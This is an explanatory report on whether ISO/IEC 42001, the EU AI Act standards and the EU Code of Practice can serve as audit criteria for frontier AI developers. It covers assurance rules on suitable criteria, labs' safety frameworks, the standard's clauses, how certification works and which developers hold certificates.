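# ISO/IEC 42001, EU harmonised AI standards and the EU Code of Practice as criteria for auditing frontier AI developers

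## What makes a document usable as audit criteria?

ISO/IEC 42001, the European standards for the EU's 2024 AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are sets of requirements for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. European standards bodies write the AI Act standards at the European Commission's request, and the first, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary text for companies that make general-purpose AI models, with a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models.

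Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. Some laws now require audits of these companies, and auditors need criteria to judge them against. The three documents are natural candidates because they already exist and carry some legal or commercial weight. Whether they are suitable depends on the auditing profession's fairly exact rules about what can serve as criteria.

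### Criteria, evidence, findings

The usual audit vocabulary comes from ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and using it to judge how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. The audit criteria are the "set of requirements used as a reference against which objective evidence is compared", and can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. Audit evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criteria, such as records or statements of fact. An audit finding is the result of evaluating that evidence against the criteria, and indicates conformity or nonconformity. The audit conclusion is the overall result the auditor reaches after considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit.

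Suppose a company must review its risk assessment at least once every twelve months. That requirement is the criterion. The auditor asks for the dated reviews, which are the evidence, finds that the last two are fourteen months apart, and records a nonconformity. In the audit conclusion, the auditor decides whether the lapse is serious enough to change the overall verdict.

An organisation can audit itself (a first-party audit), a customer can audit a supplier (second-party), and an independent body can audit either (third-party). In all three cases, ISO expects auditors to rely on samples because time and money are limited. ISO also says good auditing enables separate auditors to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which is very hard when the criteria are loose, even for careful auditors.

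### When criteria are suitable

ISO's definition doesn't address the quality of the requirements, so a company's one-page policy can serve as audit criteria as readily as a statute. Accountants have a stricter rule, developed for assurance engagements, in which a practitioner gathers evidence and gives a written conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in some piece of information. Audits of financial statements are the familiar case. For other subjects, such as royalty payments or anti-bribery procedures, the general standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for professional accountants.

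Before accepting such an engagement, the practitioner must determine whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. The table below explains each in plain words and gives an invented requirement that lacks it.

| Characteristic | What suitable criteria do | A requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Lead to information that helps the report's users make decisions | "The developer has a web page about safety." |
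| Completeness | Omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | "The developer tests models for dangerous capabilities before public release", when its own staff use the models for months beforehand |
| Reliability | Allow different practitioners to evaluate the same thing in a reasonably consistent way | "The developer applies appropriate safeguards." |
| Neutrality | Lead to information that is free from bias | "The developer publishes the tests in which its safeguards held." |
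| Understandability | Lead to information that the users can understand | "Models above 0.7 on suite K receive tier 2 controls", with no explanation of the suite or the tier |

The IAASB also requires that criteria be available to the report's intended users. The simplest way to do this is to publish them, but the practitioner can also set them out in the report. "The developer follows its confidential security policy" does not meet this requirement, even if the policy is good, because readers cannot tell what the developer is following. Criteria may be available only to particular users, such as the parties to a contract, but the practitioner must then alert readers to this in the report.

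A practitioner who finds at the outset that the criteria are unsuitable, and cannot get them changed, must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. In that case, they still may not claim to have followed the standard. A practitioner who discovers the problem midway must consider withdrawing and, if they stay, must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or disclaim any conclusion. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that criteria unsuitable for "reasonable" assurance are equally unsuitable for "limited" assurance, in which the practitioner does less work and accepts more risk of being wrong. Importantly for AI, IAASB allows a practitioner to audit part of a subject in its own right when suitable criteria exist only for that part. The practitioner may need to make clear in the report that the rest was not covered.

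A policy document is most likely to fail as audit criteria because it is too vague. ICAEW's test for laws and regulations is whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared" under the text. If they could, the text is probably too vague to use alone, and management has to write down how it has applied the law to its own case. ICAEW also considers ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, unsuitable for assurance by itself, so somebody has to convert it into control objectives specific to the company. ISO/IEC 42001 probably has at least some of the same difficulty, since both are management system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes and have no direct bearing on how safe its product is.

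A practitioner may presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The same applies to criteria from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, provided they are relevant to what the report's users need to know. An ISO standard has a fair claim to this presumption. The presumption does not cover a policy that a company wrote for itself, so the practitioner must assess that policy's suitability from scratch.

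The five characteristics can also conflict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which one respondent complained that making a red line more concrete detaches it from the danger that prompted it. The respondent was discussing AI systems that speed up AI research, but the point applies generally. Auditors can agree on a hard number, but it may measure the wrong thing. IAASB leaves the relative weight of the characteristics to professional judgement. This is probably the only workable rule, though it means that two practitioners can disagree about whether criteria are suitable.

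### What an audit can test

Auditors of an AI company can have quite different aims, and a document that suits one may be useless for another. For example, a developer may worry about people using its model to make biological weapons.

In a process audit, the auditor checks, for example, that someone is responsible for assessing a given risk, that the assessment took place on schedule, and that senior managers saw the result. The evidence is mostly records and interviews. ISO/IEC 42001 provides criteria for this kind of audit, and Bodkin and colleagues describe it as a standard for auditing whether management processes exist. A company can pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model if its process led to a bad decision.

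The auditor can instead test the model or the system around it, for example whether the model can give a novice real help in producing a pathogen, or whether the filters that should block such help hold up under attack. The criteria for these tests have to state a level of performance, and the evidence comes from experiments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) judges that audits of the model itself give the most direct signal about dangerous capabilities. It also rates them the most expensive kind of audit and the fastest to go out of date, because attackers find new techniques and major releases arrive roughly every 110 days. What a model might help someone do is also partly a forecast, and IAASB warns practitioners to expect less objective evidence about the future than about the past.

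An auditor can also use a company's public promise to do something in certain circumstances as the criterion and compare it with what the company did, though a company that promises little will pass easily. If the company promised to strengthen its filters before releasing a model with a given capability, the auditor needs the date staff detected the capability, the release date, and proof that the stronger filters were in place between the two.

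Gomez and colleagues instead divide audits by where a risk arises, whether in the model, the surrounding technical systems or governance. An audit in one of these areas can still check a process, a property or a promise. For instance, an auditor looking at protection against model theft could check that staff review access rights every quarter (a process), hire someone to attempt the theft (a property), or see whether the company installed the protection it had announced (a promise). Gomez and colleagues are pessimistic about practice as of December 2025. Developers bought outside tests of particular capabilities and held security certificates, but there was little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

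### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published document in which a frontier developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These capabilities usually concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which the framework requires the developer's stated safeguards.

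Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version set required safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. GovAI lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since built on such frameworks.

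The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a threshold works. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and has two thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a newsletter article from AI Lab Watch, reproduces the High threshold for self-improvement. A model meets it if it would help OpenAI as much as hiring a "highly performant" mid-career engineer to assist each of the company's researchers. Meeting this threshold triggers a set of security controls. For a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse if it deploys the model outside the company.

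As audit criteria, these lines are publicly available and clearly address something important. They are much less reliable, because an auditor would have to decide what counts as "highly performant" and how to measure the equivalence, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Their neutrality is also open to doubt, because OpenAI wrote the threshold and judges whether its safeguards suffice. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal advisory group makes recommendations on this and OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

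OpenAI required safeguards during development for models at the Critical threshold, but according to AI Lab Watch it had not yet specified what they were, so an auditor would have had nothing to compare with the evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework. Anyone auditing the company against its promises must therefore first establish which version applied on which date.

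### Four questions for each document

The rules on criteria and the different objects of audit reduce to four questions that an auditor can ask about ISO/IEC 42001, the European standards and the Code of Practice.

The first test is whether the document covers frontier models, which means checking its relevance and completeness for the catastrophic risks their developers must manage. Requirements for a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool may be clear, neutral and complete for that purpose, yet address none of the concerns about a model with dangerous capabilities in biology.

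An auditor can work with targets set by the document or by the company, but where the company set them, conformity means only that the company did what it had decided to do. The IAASB tells practitioners to consider who selected the criteria and how much scope for bias there is in applying them. It considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the report's intended users helped select the criteria.

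Audit criteria should be specific enough for two auditors to reach the same finding from the same evidence. This can depend on whether the document clarifies words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "acceptable" elsewhere in the text.

Outsiders also need to be able to read the document. A regulator, customer or journalist who learns that a developer conforms to it needs to know what it contains. Official status does not guarantee access. ISO sells its standards, and the American National Standards Institute's web shop, for example, shows only the opening pages of ISO's auditing guidelines to people who have not bought them.

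## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of a company?

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 fill about twelve pages, and annexes take up most of the rest. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is India's edition, identical to the text that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI products can apply the standard, so the same requirements have to suit both a hospital that buys scheduling software and a company that trains frontier models.

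The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, which is made up of policies, objectives and processes. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks guidance. According to its introduction, the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes. Companies can draw on other frameworks and standards, along with their own experience, when deciding how to manage risk, data quality and the life cycle of their systems.

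### Clauses 4 to 10

Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the auditable requirements, most of which oblige the company to do something but let it decide what that involves.

| Clause | What every company must do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role, the issues and outside parties that matter, and the scope of the management system | Which issues and parties matter, and which parts of the business are in scope |
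| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy that commits it to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement, and assign responsibilities | The rest of the policy |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat risks, plan impact assessments, and set AI objectives | The criteria, the methods, the controls and the objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, keep evidence that staff are competent, and control documents | What counts as competent |
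| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments, and monitor whether controls work | How often, and what counts as a significant change |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure performance, run internal audits and hold management reviews | What to measure, and how often to audit and review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities, look for their causes and keep records | Which corrective action fits the problem |

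*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks these clauses into 159 questions that an auditor can check one at a time. Many of the questions, such as whether a company has a written AI policy, have clear answers.

An auditor starts with the scope, because it determines what the other clauses apply to. The company sets the scope itself, after considering the issues and outside parties it has identified. A developer could include the products it sells and leave out its research models, and the auditor would then examine only the products. Climate change is the only specific hazard that clause 4 requires every company to consider, and the company must decide whether it is relevant.

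### Risk criteria and risk assessment

Under clause 6.1.1, a company must establish and maintain AI risk criteria that help it distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The clause does not set a maximum level of risk for all companies, or list the risks for which a company must set its own. The US standards agency NIST published a table matching its own AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table pairs this clause with the item in which organisations determine and document their "risk tolerances", which is a fair description of what the company must supply.

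The company then needs a process for assessing risks (clause 6.1.2). Staff identify the risks and estimate each one's consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, its realistic likelihood. They assign each risk a level, compare it with the criteria and decide which risks to treat first. The company must design the process so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". This is one of the more demanding requirements in the standard, since an auditor can ask a company to show that two teams assessing the same model would reach roughly the same results.

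A company must identify the risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and it sets those objectives itself. ISO and IEC define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, so a missed sales opportunity and a harmful product both count. A developer whose objectives concern only reliability and revenue could leave misuse by terrorists off its list of risks and argue that it had followed this clause, although the separate impact assessment makes that argument harder.

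### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability

After assessing its risks, the company must choose how to treat them and determine which controls it needs (clause 6.1.3). A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a content filter or a rule that two people must approve a release. The company must compare its controls with the reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any it needs, and add its own if the list isn't enough.

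The company records the result in its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding each one. For example, a company with no suppliers might exclude the control on suppliers. The statement is valuable to an auditor because it turns a general standard into specific claims about one company.

The company can justify excluding a control by pointing to a risk assessment that found it unnecessary. If lenient criteria class a risk as acceptable, the assessment gives no reason to treat it, and the company can properly leave out the control that would have reduced it. The statement of applicability will still be complete, and the auditor will find that it agrees with the risk assessment.

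The company must also write a risk treatment plan and get "designated management" to approve the plan and the remaining risk. These managers need not be independent of the team that wants to release the product.

### The impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 also requires an AI system impact assessment. The company must assess how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. This is probably the most useful requirement in the standard for frontier developers, because it explicitly covers misuse. A developer whose model can explain how to culture a pathogen would struggle to claim that misuse was unforeseeable.

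*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the impact assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact on people or society, but Clause 6.1.4 does not limit it to those systems. The idea may come from the guidance in Annex B, which suggests that companies define when to carry out an assessment, such as after a change in how critical a system's purpose is.

The duty to "consider" the results is weak, though. A company satisfies the clause if it documents a severe potential harm, considers it, and then judges the risk acceptable under its own criteria. It can also decide who, if anyone, outside the company sees the assessment.

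### Operation, internal audit and management review

Clause 8 requires the company to carry out the plans it made under clause 6. The company must perform risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur" (8.2). It must implement the risk treatment plan, verify that it works, and revise treatments that do not (8.3). Impact assessments follow nearly the same timing rule as risk assessments (8.4). The company must keep the results of all three, so an auditor should find dated records.

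Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require assessments at regular intervals or after significant changes. An auditor might expect both, which is sensible practice. Read literally, though, the "or" would allow a company that assesses its risks every January to release a much more capable model in June without a new assessment. The company's own procedures usually matter more than the clause on this point.

Internal audits have to establish whether the management system meets both the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether staff apply it effectively (9.2). The company must define the criteria and scope of each audit, choose auditors so that the audit is objective and impartial, and report the results to the relevant managers. It can hire an outside firm to do the audits. Because the company's own requirements count, an auditor can hold it to a promise in an internal procedure even if the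 standard didn't require that promise.

Top management must then review the management system at planned intervals (9.3). The review must cover earlier actions, changes in circumstances, opportunities for improvement, and trends in nonconformities, measurements and audit results. The list does not include risk assessments, so a developer's senior managers could satisfy the clause without looking at the results of dangerous-capability tests, unless the company counted those tests among its measurements.

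### Annex A and the other annexes

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine headings. It states ten objectives because the heading on the AI system life cycle has two, although people often speak of nine.

| Heading | Controls | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Policies related to AI | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
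| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data used for the system |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess and document potential effects on society |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Define tests for the system and criteria for using them |
| Data for AI systems | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Ensure that use follows the intended purpose |
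| Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among partners and suppliers |

Most of these controls require a company to define, document or assess something, and only two state an explicit minimum. A company must keep event logs at least while a system is in use, and its arrangements for running a system should include at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The controls on testing and release, which matter most for a dangerous model, state no explicit minimum. The company chooses the tests and the criteria, writes a deployment plan, and ensures that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment.

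The introduction to Annex A explains that companies do not have to use every control in it and can design their own. The "normative" label that ISO and IEC give Annexes A and B is therefore misleading, since it usually marks text that forms part of a standard's requirements. Clause 6.1.3 does require a company to compare its controls with the list in Annex A and justify what it leaves out. Surve and colleagues accordingly treat Annexes A and B as adding no requirements for conformity. However, clause 8.1 requires a company to implement the controls it has chosen, so an auditor can record a nonconformity if a control appears in the statement of applicability but has not been implemented.

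Annex B has advice on implementing each control, but companies do not need to justify ignoring it. Some of it is good, such as the recommendation that processes for reporting concerns include options for anonymity, qualified staff with powers to investigate, and protection from reprisals. If a system fails its evaluation criteria, the company "should reconsider or manage the deficiencies" of its intended use and address the effects on people, which is much milder than a commitment to stop.

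Annexes C and D are informative, so they contain no requirements. Annex C lists possible objectives, such as fairness, privacy, safety and security, and sources of risk, such as poor data, faulty hardware and a high level of automation. Annex D covers using the standard in different sectors and alongside other management system standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

### The companion standards

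Clause 6.1.1 refers to ISO/IEC 23894, which a company can consult for help with its risk criteria. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, to AI. It follows the same structure and adds AI-specific advice where the committee thought it necessary. It adds nothing to three of the general principles, including the one on tailoring risk management to the organisation, but it does add advice on others, such as to consult a wide range of people inside and outside the company and to set up ways of spotting emerging risks. It has a clause on defining risk criteria, but the whole document is guidance that any organisation can customise.

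ISO/IEC 42005, published on 28 May 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems (IEC, 2025). The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), includes a template and clauses on when to carry out an assessment, who approves it, and how to deal with failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. One clause covers thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, which sound similar to those in a frontier safety framework, but because the document is guidance, the company still chooses the thresholds.

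The two companion documents also help separate impact assessment from risk assessment, which people often confuse. The UK trade association techUK explains in *Why consider AI system impact assessments* that an impact assessment identifies foreseeable effects, whereas a risk assessment focuses on strategies for mitigating them.

Neither document creates requirements for a company seeking conformity with ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can record a nonconformity for failure to use the template in ISO/IEC 42005 only if the developer's own procedure requires staff to use it.

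### An invented example: a developer sets its own bar

In this invented example, a developer called Tarn sells access to a chatbot and worries that somebody might use it to make a biological weapon. It hires biologists to write 100 dangerous requests and send them to the chatbot with its filters switched on. Tarn decides that the misuse risk is acceptable if the chatbot gives useful help with no more than 20 of them. It documents this limit, gets the designated manager to approve it, and reviews it every January. Tarn's procedure also requires staff to repeat the test before releasing any new model.

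In January the chatbot helps with 12 requests, so the risk is acceptable. On 20 June Tarn releases a more capable model without repeating the test. The table shows this lapse and some other things an auditor might find when they arrive in the autumn.

| Finding | Requirement | Nonconformity? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not repeat the test before the June release | Assessment after significant changes (8.2) and following its own process (8.1) | Yes |
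| The filters in the statement of applicability are missing from one product | Implementing the chosen controls (8.1) | Yes |
| Nobody approved the remaining risk | Approval by designated management (6.1.3) | Yes |
| Two teams score the same answers and count 12 and 31 successes | Consistent and comparable results (6.1.2) | Probably |
| Outside biologists would have set the limit at 1 | None | No |
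| Tarn raises the limit from 20 to 35 after a result of 31, with approval and a record | Planned changes to the system (6.3), which Tarn has met | No |

The missed test is the easiest finding to defend. Tarn might argue that its yearly assessment satisfies the "or" in clause 8.2, but its own procedure rules this out. If Tarn had promised only a yearly test, the auditor would have had a much weaker case. Companies that promise more in their procedures risk more findings, which unfortunately gives them a reason to promise less.

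The auditor can ask whether the limit exists, whether it separates acceptable from unacceptable risk, and whether staff compared the result with it. Tarn meets all three conditions. The auditor may think that helping with 20 dangerous requests out of 100 is reckless, and may well be right, but the standard has no clause under which to record this. In Surve and colleagues' grading scheme, an auditor can note an "opportunity for improvement" where a company meets a requirement but the evidence supports a specific improvement. The auditor could use this to suggest that Tarn explain its choice of 20, but Tarn could decline to act on the suggestion.

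The auditor would have stronger grounds for a finding if the limit contradicted Tarn's AI policy, a law or a contract. Suppose the policy promised that Tarn's products would never give meaningful help with biological weapons. The risk assessment process has to align with the AI policy, so a limit of 20 would be a nonconformity. Tarn could fix it by lowering the limit or softening the policy. A stricter limit in a law or contract would also give the auditor grounds, since the policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. Dhiman says more generally that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or, in the EU, law.

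### Is the standard suitable as criteria?

The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant and reasonably complete for readers of an audit report who want to know whether a developer has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them on schedule and corrects its mistakes. However, the clauses do not specify how much risk is too much, which is the information most likely to affect the decision of readers who want to know whether the developer's model is too dangerous to release.

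Auditors can assess some clauses more reliably than others. Two auditors should agree on whether an approval exists or an assessment took place on time. They are less likely to agree on whether resources are adequate, a corrective action is "appropriate", or a control is "necessary". Surve and colleagues wrote 26 rules for turning an auditor's notes into findings, and the same notes always produce the same finding. But they say this does not show that two auditors would write the same notes.

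They also tried their method on an imaginary operator of autonomous vehicles. Almost 90% of the audited items conformed to the standard, but only 34% of the conforming items reached the method's "High-assurance" category, which reflects how mature each practice is relative to the risk. Other ways of defining the category gave between 22% and 46%. Because the company is imaginary and the category is the method's own, the figures don't show how real companies perform, but they illustrate how a company can meet a requirement in a way that gives little assurance.

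Neutrality is the hardest characteristic to satisfy. ISO and IEC have no stake in a particular developer's result, but the IAASB's presumption of suitability does not cover the parts that the company writes. Tarn chose the limit, knows roughly how its chatbot will score, and gains commercially from a pass. A practitioner would therefore have to assess the limit separately.

A practitioner could partly address this by setting out the company's risk criteria in the report alongside the standard. The standard does not require the company to publish them. It requires the AI policy and the list of necessary controls to be available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and it sets no such rule for the risk criteria. A customer who reads that Tarn conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 would understand the statement but could not find out about the 20.

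## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about a frontier developer?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a written statement by a private firm, called a certifier, that a company's AI management system meets the standard. ISO and IEC do not inspect companies or issue certificates themselves. A certifier can obtain accreditation, a national body's formal recognition that it is competent to certify. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certifiers in the US, and the UK Accreditation Service does so in Britain. Accreditation for this standard is still fairly new. The UK body accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026, according to an article by Anda Bologa for CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European policy.

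### How a company gets certified

Certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation body, reproduces requirements from both. A certifier seeking accreditation lists which of its documents deals with each requirement, and NABCB's assessors record whether it complies. Accreditors can also send observers to a certifier's audits.

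The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They must point out anything that could become a nonconformity, so the company can fix it before stage 2. In stage 2, they check that the management system works in practice and that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

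Checking whether a company follows its own procedures could be very useful for frontier developers. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the audit criteria include the processes a company has documented for its management system. A certifier could therefore record a nonconformity when staff break the developer's safety framework, but probably only if the developer has made the framework part of that system.

Certification runs in three-year cycles. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify, and a recertification audit in the third year. A frontier developer could put out about three major releases between one surveillance audit and the next, at the rate that Gomez and colleagues give. The company must tell the certifier without delay about anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard.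 The examples in NABCB's form include new owners, changes in key staff and major changes to processes, but not a more capable model, though a developer could reasonably decide that one qualifies.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets minimum qualifications for auditors (ISO/IEC, 2025). Each auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of experience related to AI systems. They also need at least 24 hours of relevant training, and they need recent experience auditing management systems, totalling ten audit days or three full audits.

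A team leader must have gained experience under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001 can count instead, presumably because few such auditors existed in 2025. During that period, some team leaders may have done most of their auditing in information security.

The audit team as a whole must know every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and understand software development. It must also be able to trace signs of a seriously harmful incident back to the relevant part of the management system. The certifier decides what else the team must know for each client, based on the technical field (such as natural language processing) or the use (such as fraud detection).

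None of these minimum requirements mentions tests for dangerous capabilities. Auditors must know the risks of the client's business sector, which a conscientious certifier could read as including biological or cyber misuse. Still, an auditor with one year of AI experience can check that a developer ran its biology tests on schedule, but is unlikely to know whether the tests were good. The certifier may bring in a technical expert, who works under an auditor's direction.

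ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to calculate audit time using an annex to the standard. They cannot reduce the total, and must add time where they need to evaluate corrections. The annex and a set of worked examples fill 14 of the document's 31 pages. These rules make sense because certifiers that compete for clients would otherwise be tempted to offer shorter audits.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate must identify the company, the standard, the scope and the expiry or recertification date. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also include the version of the statement of applicability behind it and a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Auditdata's *Certificate*, which covers the Danish company's use of AI in software development and consulting, carries this notice. A certified company also may not refer to its certification in a way that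 implies the certifier has certified a product. A developer can therefore say that its AI management system is certified, but not that its chatbot is certified.

The developer sets the scope of its management system, but under ISO/IEC 42006 the certifier must ensure that the scope for certification includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This requirement should stop a developer from certifying a chatbot while leaving out the team that tests it. It is less clear that the requirement would stop a developer from leaving out a whole model.

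Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the company adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead. The rule is sensible for frontier developers, who have strong reasons to keep technical details secret.

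### Sampling, fees and confidentiality

Certification audits rely on samples, and at the closing meeting the auditors must tell the company that this makes their conclusions uncertain.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers explain their work to an independent examiner. They calculate that if 10% of the work would fail, the auditor must examine at least 22 pieces to have a 90% chance of finding a failure. The same arithmetic applies to a certifier that checks release records. If a developer skipped a required test before one release in ten, an auditor who checked five releases picked at random would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding a lapse.

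The company pays the certifier for the first audit and later ones. This is an obvious conflict of interest, which the rules reduce but cannot remove. Certifiers must monitor whether financial pressure compromises their impartiality, and they may not do their clients' internal audits or advise them on management systems. ISO/IEC specify that the ban on advice covers AI, information security, data protection and risk management, and they bar certifiers from outsourcing work on ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

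Outsiders learn very little about what the auditors found. The certifier gives its report to the company and can't share nearly any information about the company with third parties unless the company consents in writing or the law requires disclosure. A customer can usually see the certificate and its scope, but not the nonconformities the auditors found.

Companies can choose to publish more. Microsoft makes the certificate and the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot available on its Service Trust Portal. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, had produced no findings. This is a good sign for its management system, but without the report readers cannot tell what the auditors sampled.

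### Which developers hold certificates

At least two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, hold accredited certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and named the certifier as Schellman, a US firm accredited by ANAB. Bodkin and colleagues looked up both certificates in an international register in July 2026 and found that Schellman had also issued OpenAI's. They describe both as covering model development as well as products.

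Other large technology companies hold certificates. Microsoft (2025) announced one for two of its Copilot products in March 2025, and it has another for its Azure AI Foundry Models service and Security Copilot. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) reports that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. CEPA includes Google Cloud among the certified companies but does not give the scope of its certificate.

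| Company | Certifier (accreditor) | Date | Scope | Does it cover model training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman (ANAB) | Announced January 2025 | Claude models, their deployments and "AI Research & Development activities supporting the above services" | Probably |
| OpenAI | Schellman (ANAB) | In the register by July 2026 | Management system supporting the development and deployment of OpenAI's models and products, as AI producer, developer and provider | Probably |
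| IBM | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Management system for the Granite language models | Possibly |
| Microsoft | Mastermind (International Accreditation Service) | Announced March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat | Apparently not |
| Microsoft | Mastermind (International Accreditation Service) | Unconfirmed | Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot | Apparently not |
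| AWS | Unconfirmed | Announced November 2024 | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe | Apparently not |
| Google Cloud | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Parts of its AI operations | Unclear |

Bologa does not name Meta, Mistral or xAI as certified, but her article is not a register, so they may also hold certificates. Schellman gives Google DeepMind and Mistral AI as examples of "AI producers", which describes what the companies do, not whether they are certified.

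Schellman explains that AI producers are organisations that design, build or train AI, not those that only provide it to customers. OpenAI's scope names the AI producer role and mentions development, so it very likely includes training. Anthropic's wording is a little harder to interpret. Training a model that Anthropic will sell clearly supports its services, but training an experimental model that it never plans to offer might not.

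The statements of applicability might resolve this, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its own, so outsiders cannot see which controls either company left out or why. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic's certificate depends on version 1.4 of its statement, dated 31 July 2025, and OpenAI's on version 1.1, dated 8 November 2025.

The companies' pages for customers can also mislead. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of its consumer plans to a different article. The certificate's scope names the Claude models themselves, but a reader could easily conclude that it covers only the commercial products.

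OpenAI's certificate is harder to find. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows which of its business products fall under ISO/IEC 27001, the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 and SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on security controls, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The four ISO certifications named in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* do not include ISO/IEC 42001 either. The fact that the certificate covers a management system and not products probably does not explain the omission, because the same is true of ISO/IEC 27001. The register is a better guide than either page.

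### The dispute over what a certificate proves

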